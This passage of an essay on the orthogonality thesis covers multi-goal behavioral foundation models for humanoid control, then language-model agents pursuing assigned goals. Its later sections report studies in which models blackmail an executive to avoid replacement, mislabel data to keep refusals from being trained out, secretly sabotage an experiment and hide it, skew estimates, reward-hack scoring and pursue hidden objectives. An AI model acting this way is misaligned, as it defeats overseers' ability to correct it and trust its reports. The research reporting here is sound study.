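1. Average *r*(*s*) × B(*s*) over the recorded states. The result is *z*.
2. In each state, take the action with the largest F(*s*, *a*, *z*) · *z*.

For example, a robot in a hall can go left to a clip bench or right to a greenhouse, and it stays wherever it goes. Half of its records come from the hall and a quarter from each of the other places. B is (1, 0) for the bench, (0, 1) for the greenhouse and (0, 0) for the hall. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, going left is worth 9 steps at the bench. Dividing that by the bench's share of the records gives F = (36, 0) for going left. The same calculation gives F = (0, 36) for going right.

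A reward of 1 at the bench gives *z* = (0.25, 0). Going left then scores 36 × 0.25 = 9 and going right scores 0, so the robot goes left. A penalty of 1 at the bench gives *z* = (−0.25, 0), so going left scores −9 and the robot goes to the greenhouse instead. The robot needs no retraining for either goal and doesn't simulate any plans.

Touati and Ollivier prove that if F and B are exact, this procedure gives an optimal policy for every bounded reward function. A policy's value is the time it spends in each state multiplied by the reward there, added up over all states. If F · B gives those times exactly, F · *z* is the true value of each action under the policy that *z* selects. That policy always takes the action with the highest such value, which makes it optimal.

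The guarantee weakens gradually if F and B are slightly wrong. If the average error in F · B is at most ε from every starting point, the loss is at most 3ε times the largest total that rewards of that size could produce. With an error of 0.01, the loss is at most 3% of that total. An error that small is demanding, since the quantity the robot has to approximate is 36 in the example.

### What a short list of numbers leaves out

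The example fails if the robot's goal is to stay in the hall. *z* is then (0, 0) and every action scores 0, so the scores don't favor staying. This happens because two numbers aren't enough to describe rewards in three places.

In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove that an exact representation needs at least as many numbers as there are combinations of state and action, so a world with continuous states would need infinitely many. With fewer numbers, the predicted values for some rewards can be wrong by any amount. These errors are a worst case, and a wrong value doesn't always lead to a wrong action. But a smaller representation always loses information about the reward. If a reward table has a million entries and *z* has 100, at least 999,900 of the million independent ways in which tables can differ have no effect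 on *z*.

What F and B have learned to represent determines which goals the agent pursues poorly. Touati and Ollivier expect them to capture long journeys first and to represent local detail less precisely. In their maze, an agent using 25 numbers often stopped right beside its goal. About 100 numbers were enough for navigation in the video game Ms. Pacman, where the best version matched an agent trained specifically to reach goals. A designer who knows that the reward will depend only on position can also train B on position alone, which rules out goals about anything else.

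Training is also difficult because F and the policies depend on each other. Zheng and colleagues found no guarantee that the usual algorithm converges. They propose learning F and B for one fixed policy, the one that produced the training data, and improving on it once for each new reward. Although this is a more modest goal, the method performed 24% better on average across ten test domains.

### Meta Motivo

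Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, used this method to build Meta Motivo, which controls a simulated human body. Their training data included 8,902 motion-capture recordings, about 29 hours of people moving in ways such as walking and dancing. The recordings showed only how the bodies moved, with no rewards attached. Meta Motivo also practised in the simulator for 30 million steps, while a second network learned to tell its movements from the recorded ones and was used to make its movements more human-like.

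A user can prompt it with a reward function, a pose to reach or a motion to imitate. For a reward function, the software scores 100,000 stored states and combines the results into a *z* of 256 numbers. For a pose, it computes *z* by applying B to the pose. For a motion, it computes a new *z* at every time step from the next few frames.

Tirinzoni and colleagues compared their model with specialists they trained separately for each reward, pose or motion. They also trained a larger version of the model, with 288 million parameters instead of 25 million.

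| Test | Meta Motivo, as a share of the specialists' score | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward, 45 reward functions | 61% | 72% |
| Staying close to a pose, 50 poses | 69% | 84% |
| Reaching the pose at all | 48% | 67% |
| Following an unfamiliar motion throughout | 88% | 89% |

The shortfall is a measure of the performance Meta Motivo loses by accepting many objectives. Some of it comes from the size of the network, since the larger version narrowed the gap on rewards from 39% to 28%. The comparison also favours the specialists. For rewards and poses, Tirinzoni and colleagues used the best of five training runs for each specialist, but the average of five for Meta Motivo. Each reward specialist also trained for 30 million steps, as many as Meta Motivo had for all its objectives, so training all 45 took 1.35 billion steps per set of runs.

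Planning from scratch earned more reward than Meta Motivo but was far slower. A planner that could try out actions in the exact simulator earned 72% of the specialists' reward, but took at least half an hour to produce ten seconds of movement. Meta Motivo took 12 seconds, including the time to work out *z*.

### Which objectives fare worst

The next table groups the reward functions by type. The maximum score is 300, one point per time step, and the percentages are shares of the specialists' score.

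| Task | Specialists' score | Meta Motivo | Planner with exact simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 274 | 89% | 82% |
| Moving upright | 251 | 87% | 102% |
| Poses on the ground | 275 | 71% | 88% |
| Moving while low | 271 | 67% | 100% |
| Raising the arms | 267 | 57% | 36% |
| Crawling | 211 | 48% | 54% |
| Rotating | 252 | 40% | 85% |
| Jumping | 91 | 38% | 74% |
| Handstand | 251 | 16% | 1% |

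The specialists' scores bear more directly on the orthogonality thesis than the gap does, because each specialist has only one goal. With the same amount of practice, the same learning algorithm scored 251 at both handstands and moving upright. It scored only 91 at jumping, but the simulated body can't stay in the air for 300 steps, so 91 may be close to the best possible. These scores are modest evidence for the strong form of the thesis. They cover only movements of one simulated body, and nobody has measured how close each specialist came to the best attainable score.

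The specialists also show that the goals were achievable. A specialist could do a handstand well, so Meta Motivo's 16% must come from the way it learned. Tirinzoni and colleagues say that it struggles with movements far from the motion-capture data, such as those on the ground. Its crawling scores fit this explanation. Meta Motivo got 90% of the specialist's score for holding one face-down crawling position but only 8% for crawling forward at speed in the same position. The planner got 1% for handstands for a different reason. It looked only 32 steps ahead, about one second, which is probably too short to find a way onto its hands.

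The arm-raising results suggest that the representation also contributes to the low scores. Each hand had to be low, high, or at a middle height between 1.4 and 1.6 metres. In the four tasks that used only low and high positions, Meta Motivo got between 61% and 102% of the specialists' score. In the five that included a middle position, it got between 28% and 50%. A short *z* tends to blur local details such as a band 20 centimetres wide. People may also hold their hands at that height less often, so a lack of data could be part of the cause. But scores on these tasks varied greatly between training runs that used the same recordings, so a lack of data can't be the whole explanation.

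Some objectives can't be encoded in *z*. Several of the test rewards include a penalty for forceful actions, but B describes only states, so *z* can't include the penalty. Meta Motivo also senses only its own body. It can't detect wire, so no prompt could get it to make a paperclip.

Meta Motivo's training pushes it to move like a person, which acts as another objective whatever the prompt. Fifty human judges found Meta Motivo and the specialists about equally successful at the reward tasks, and thought Meta Motivo looked more natural in 83% of cases, against 4% for the specialists. This pressure helps when a user forgets to ask for natural movement, but it would be a handicap if the user wanted movements that no person makes. It may therefore cause part of the measured performance gap, and that part would remain even if the system had to serve only one goal. Removing the pressure isn't an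 easy solution, because without it this type of training can collapse into a few useless policies.

### Separating the data from the representation

Tests in simulated mazes make it easier to tell these causes apart. In *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) report results from OGBench, a benchmark in which a four-legged robot must reach places in a maze. All the results in the table below are for the same maze, but the training data come from long journeys, short journeys or aimless exploration. HILP is another method of learning features.

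| Training data | Success with forward-backward | Success with HILP |
|---|---|---|
| Long journeys | 77.5% | 74.3% |
| Short journeys | 69.9% | 26.3% |
| Aimless exploration | 50.3% | 2.4% |

The two methods do almost equally well with good data, but with poor data both get worse and HILP fails almost completely. So a good representation can make up for some of what the data lack. A representation can also fail by making different states look too much alike. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a simple penalty against this makes a basic method competitive with more complicated ones.

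Tu and colleagues study another source of error, the step that turns a reward into *z*. The usual method picks the *z* whose predicted rewards have the smallest squared error over the recorded states. Suppose the only feature is 2 in the hall and 1 at the clip bench. The true rewards are 0.1 in the hall and 1 at the bench, but 99 of 100 records come from the hall. The best fit is *z* ≈ 0.052, which predicts rewards of about 0.105 in the hall and 0.052 at the bench. These predictions are nearly right for 99 records, but they send the robot to the hall instead of the bench. Setting *z* to −1 predicts −2 in the hall and −1 at the bench, which are far from the true rewards but correctly rank the bench above the hall.

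The method starts from the usual *z* and adjusts it to widen the gap between states with high and low rewards, while staying close to the original fit. It doesn't change the trained networks. It improved scores on 42 of 45 simulated humanoid tasks, and with data from long journeys it raised the forward-backward agent's success from 77.5% to 88.8%. These networks had therefore already learned better policies than the ones the usual *z* selected. But in a larger maze, with data from short journeys, the same agent's success fell from 51.5% to 45.7%.

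### On a physical robot

In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. They trained a policy in simulation with 40 motion-capture recordings, each several minutes long, then ran it on the real robot. The policy accepts the same three kinds of prompt as Meta Motivo.

A real robot can't measure everything about its body that is available in a simulator, and its weight and friction are never exactly as expected. Li and colleagues therefore trained the policy on a history of realistic sensor readings and randomly varied the physics. They compared it in simulation with an idealized version that had complete information and fixed physics. The realistic version earned 26% less reward on objectives stated as rewards, but its error in copying motions was only about 2% higher. This loss is separate from any loss caused by training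 one policy for many objectives, and a specialist policy for a real robot would presumably face some of it too.

If the first *z* works badly, the system can try variations in the simulator to find a better one, again without changing the networks. But some preferences are the same for every *z*. Li and colleagues penalized unsafe movements during training, such as pushing a joint to its limit, so a user who wanted the robot to do that would be working against its training. *OMG* (2026) notes that models like these work close to the level of individual movements, and adds a separate system that turns spoken commands or music into motions for the robot to follow.

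### Rewards that nobody has written down

Researchers call these systems "zero-shot" because they need no further training for a new task. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the name can mislead, since computing *z* usually requires a set of states labelled with the new reward. Without such data, the systems aren't designed to succeed at a new task on the first attempt.

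Labelling old records is easy if the reward is a formula that software can apply, but harder if it is a customer's approval. Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, point out that the agent then has to act and see what earns a reward. They propose using the trained policies to explore, by trying different values of *z* and balancing those that look best so far against those from which the agent might learn more. If the reward were exactly a weighted sum of 256 features, 256 sufficiently different observations without noise would determine *z*. If a customer approved of only one rare pose, the agent could take much longer to satisfy them, because it would learn little until it found that pose.

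## Language-model agents given goals by instruction

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, accepts a goal in ordinary words, while a humanoid controller like Meta Motivo needs a reward function, a pose or a motion. The language model's developers first train it to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. A company that builds a product on the model can give the same model a different job by editing a paragraph of its standing instructions, called the system prompt.

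An instructed model resembles the hired agent of the thought experiment. It works towards a goal that someone else chose, and it keeps the dispositions it acquired in training. Unlike the alien's engineer, it is real, so researchers can give it thousands of jobs and check whether it works equally well for every goal and which of its dispositions stay the same across goals.

### Arguing for an assigned position

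Persuasion makes a good test because the same skill can serve opposite goals. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and people argue for assigned positions on ten questions of British policy in text chats with strangers. The strangers rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. Relative to a chat about a neutral topic, the AIs moved opinion by about 13 points, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved it by 8.3. The AIs outperformed the human persuaders on all ten questions, by 3.0 to 9.6 points.

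But every persuader argued for the same side of each question, and the debaters had voted for the positions they expected to argue most persuasively. The experiment shows that the models could pursue ten assigned goals very well, but not whether they would have done as well arguing the other side. Hackenburg and colleagues cite separate experiments in which AIs persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs and to give them up, so AIs can succeed in both directions, though one may be easier.

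The AIs' advantage seems to come from the number of claims they made, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers held them to human message lengths and writing speeds, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters given extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. If that holds generally, having few facts in its favour could seriously handicap a persuader that sticks to the truth, but not one that makes things up.

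The researchers also gave one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, the job of raising money for Save the Children. People who had talked to it gave about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group did. Those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models were more persuasive when they defended positions that matched their prior beliefs, but their arguments against those beliefs were rated higher for quality. It's hard to call this a loss of competence when the two measures conflict. A model's beliefs also tend to follow the evidence in its training data, and the side with better evidence is easier for anyone to defend. Separating the effect of belief from the effect of evidence would require comparing the model with an equally able debater that believed the opposite.

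### Effort for a cause the model disfavours

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven language models do a task worse when they dislike its purpose, as a hired worker might. The researchers first had each model choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and fitted a ranking to its choices. The rankings predicted about 94% of the choices left out of the fitting, so the models' preferences were consistent.

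Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations. The researchers told it in the prompt that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the piece won a competition. That outcome was high in the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Other language models judged which piece was better without knowing which prompt had produced each one. The researchers made three further comparisons in the same way.

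| First prompt | Second prompt | Judges preferred the first |
|---|---|---|
| Winning funds an outcome the model ranks high | Winning funds an outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Stresses how important it is to do well | Does not | 76.8% |
| Calls the model a "world-class" writer or translator | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Winning funds a harmful cause | Names no cause | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The second and third show that the models were able to do better work and that the judges could recognize it, so the test could have detected a difference in effort.

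This is good evidence that these models don't put in less effort when their work benefits a cause they rank low. It's weaker evidence that they could pursue such a cause well if it were the goal itself, because the task was always to write a good essay or translation, and a model that ignored the sponsor would have produced the same result. In an exploratory experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026), by Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, models had to bring about the outcome itself by completing a money transfer, and they put more effort into it when they favoured the recipient.

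Harmful causes did lower the quality of the work, even after Zhou and Ackerman had removed outright refusals. The drop probably comes from the models' training, not from harmful goals being harder to pursue competently. Developers train models to avoid helping with harm, and some of that reluctance seems to remain when a model agrees to do the job. An agent with the harmful cause as its final goal would have no such reluctance.

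Models also have preferences about the work itself. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports experiments in which 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose. They chose shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, even if it would help. These choices don't show that the models do tedious work badly, but if such a model could decide how to spend its time, some useful jobs might never get done.

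### An assigned goal against a harm

The best-known tests of goals set by a system prompt come from *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch, Benjamin Wright and colleagues. They placed models in a simulated company and instructed them to serve American interests. Each model then learned that the company was changing direction and that an executive, who had a secret, planned to replace it. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The models didn't use blackmail when there was neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict between their goal and the company's plans. Some did when there was only the threat, so the assigned goal wasn't the only cause.

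An agent that cared only about its assigned goal would do harm whenever the goal required it, however trivial the goal was. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) tests whether one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, behaves this way. The paper pairs each of 14 goals with each of 18 harms, making 252 conflicts in which the model can keep its goal only by doing the harm.

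In separate questions, they asked the model which of two losses was worse and which of two harms was more severe, and turned the answers into a score for each goal and each harm. They then tested a simple rule:

D = constant + *b* × (importance of the goal) − *c* × (severity of the harm)

Here *b* and *c* are positive numbers fitted to the data, and the probability that the model chooses the harm is 1/(1 + e^(−D)). The rule explained 56% of the variation in D among conflicts left out of the fitting, compared with 23% for the goals alone and 30% for the harms alone.

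The model therefore weighed its assigned goal against harms, and the instruction didn't specify how much weight to give each. Writing a goal into a system prompt is more like adding a term to a long sum that training has already set than like filling in U in the clips and trees example.

How the researchers presented the conflict also mattered a lot. Putting it in a fictional story lowered D by a roughly constant amount. By their fitted line, a conflict with a 99% chance of harm when stated in a few lines would have about an 8% chance when presented in a story. But when the model responded to a story with a software command instead of a sentence, its rate of harmful actions rose from 48% to 74%.

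In the most realistic version, the model had to find the facts by reading a simulated inbox. It took the harmful action in only 2.8% of runs, but in 84% of runs it never reached a decision. In the remaining 16%, it took the harmful action about one time in six. Jaipersaud and Creager point out that an overall rate can't distinguish a model that refuses from one that fails to reach a decision. A more capable model given the same goal might reach a decision more often, so its rate of harmful action could rise even if its dispositions were the same.

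*Propensity Inference* (2026) tested 23 models with goals drawn at random from the eight that Lynch and Wright's team had used. The effect of the goal was more consistent within a family of models than between families, but the researchers found the results otherwise hard to interpret. The consistency within families may arise because models from the same developer have had similar training.

### Work that leans towards the model's values

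A model that neither refuses a task nor slacks on it can still bias the result. In one of Betley and colleagues' tests, a user asks how many black spots there are on all the giraffes in the world, and says that money will go to a good cause if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it falls on the other. The correct answer doesn't depend on which side helps the good cause, but most of the models tested gave different estimates when the sides were swapped.

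In one run, an estimate below 40 million would send the money to the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million, then 48 million, then 41 million, and finally answered 36 million. In its summarized reasoning, it repeatedly described the figures as honest. A Qwen model given a similar question wrote openly that it should aim for the good donation.

Explicit instructions can sometimes remove a bias like this. In another test, coding agents graded written answers that all came from the same model but were labelled with the names of different models. The agents gave higher marks to answers attributed to more capable models. Telling them to grade fairly removed the bias in Anthropic's agent but not in OpenAI's. Betley and colleagues add that many of the biases they found are small.

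Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, found a much larger effect. They gave models records in which another AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked them to label whether that AI had followed its instructions. The correct label was always that it hadn't. When told that this label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time, compared with 3.3% when told that the wrong label would be used this way instead.

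Opus 4.8 could evidently do the task, since it made few mistakes when the correct label would be used in favor of the refusals, and the cases differed in how that label would be used. Under the first prompt, models from other developers gave the wrong label 1% to 14% of the time. But the researchers had picked records about matters that Claude models often treat as morally important, so the other models might do worse on records that touched on their own dispositions. With a stricter definition of following instructions, Opus 4.8 gave the correct label 92.2% of the time, even when that label would be used against the refusals.

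The same team describes a simulated research project in which the model objected to an experiment and was then instructed to run it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Of the eleven other models, only one interfered secretly, and only once. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produce failures, so these rates are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use.

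Developers' published rules forbid this behaviour. Under OpenAI's rules, a model "must not adopt, optimize for, or directly pursue any additional goals". Anthropic instructs Claude not to sabotage tasks or secretly withhold effort, though it may openly decline. Both companies are in effect trying to build a hired agent that either does the job properly or refuses it. The experiments suggest that they have only partly succeeded, and that a model's competence at an assigned task can depend on whether its other dispositions favour the result.

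### Refusals from outside the model

A refusal can come from safeguards added to a model rather than from the model itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

The previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, also shared a model. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on their release, separate software screened requests to Fable 5 and flagged those on certain subjects. The system could then refuse a flagged request or pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic expected the two versions to be about equally well aligned because the underlying model was the same.

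A test of whether a planner stays competent when its goal changes is fair only if the goals reach that planner, and outsiders often can't be sure that they do. Suppose a tester gave Fable 5 a hundred different goals and it seemed to do badly on those that involved chemistry. A weaker model could have answered some of these, and no model may have answered others, so the results wouldn't show that Fable 5 lacked the skill to pursue such goals.

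### Working for the score

An instruction can also fail to remove a model's tendency to pursue whatever measures success. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes got high scores on programming tasks by exploiting the scoring instead of solving the problem. It did so in about 30% of runs on one set of research tasks, where the scoring method was usually visible to the model, but in less than 1% of runs on a larger set of general software tasks. When METR asked o3 whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted, it answered no.

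The model behaved like the clip maker who received a dollar for every clip and stopped caring whether they gripped paper. Developers train models on tasks that software can score, so training reinforces a habit of raising the score even where this defeats the purpose of the task. The model understood the assigned goal well enough to know that it was doing something else. This supports the thesis, because it shows a skilled agent working towards a goal that nobody chose and that most people would find pointless. But it also shows that stating a goal clearly doesn't ensure that the agent's skill will serve it.

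### Is the instructed goal a final goal?

A language model told to raise money for a charity may do it only because training has made it follow instructions. Raising the money would then be an instrumental goal, or something weaker, since it isn't clear that a language model has final goals. Armstrong's informal definition avoids this question because it depends only on outcomes. By that standard, the model and its prompt together can have the goal, just as a gunman and a victim together can in his example of a program made up of both.

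On a stricter definition, experiments with instructions are mainly relevant to the first two steps of Yudkowsky's argument. They show that one trained network can plan well for many different goals, and that much of its skill doesn't depend on why it is pursuing them. But they can't show that an agent would do as well if one of those goals were its final goal, and they cover only goals that the model accepts.

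Retraining comes closer to changing the final goal, because it alters the network instead of the text the network reads.

### Changing the goal by retraining

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports an early, accidental example. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI were training a small language model to write text that people would rate highly, but a programming error reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write what people would rate lowest. Reversing the reward would usually have produced gibberish, but the error also reversed another term in the training objective, and the text stayed fluent. The raters had been told to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

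The training procedure worked as well for the reversed objective as for the intended one. As with the software that proposed toxic molecules, the information people had supplied about what to avoid guided the system toward producing it. But the task was only to continue short passages of text, which requires little planning.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues deliberately gave a language model an unusual objective. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that predicts how people would rate an answer. Marks's team wrote documents describing dozens of invented flaws in reward models, such as giving higher ratings to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the language model on these documents and then trained it to exploit some of the flaws. It also exploited other flaws that were described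 only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high ratings from reward models rather than a set of separate behaviours.

In most conversations the model behaved like an ordinary assistant. Four teams tried to discover its objective. The three that could examine its network and training data succeeded, and the one that could only talk to it failed. The model had kept the skills of a normal assistant while having an objective that users wouldn't have guessed from talking to it. This is roughly what one would expect if the thesis were true, although the researchers measured whether people could detect the objective, not how efficiently the model pursued it.

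Retraining can also change much more than its designers intend. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) describes training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The original model gave none. The broader change didn't appear when the user in the examples asked for the same code for a computer security class, so the model apparently generalized from the implied intention behind the code.

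Training GPT-4o to write insecure code also changed many of its other dispositions. This counts against picturing a language model as a planner whose objective can be replaced without changing anything else. Training a model to care only about paperclips might likewise change its conduct elsewhere. But the orthogonality thesis doesn't require every design to have a separately replaceable objective, and the retrained model is itself another combination of ability and conduct.

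The first retrained models often gave confused answers as well as harmful ones, so it was unclear how much ability they had kept. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues got more coherent answers in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training models on other kinds of bad advice, such as wrong medical recommendations. Up to 40% of the resulting answers were misaligned, and 99% were coherent. But a model can give coherent answers and still have become worse at carrying out a long and difficult plan.
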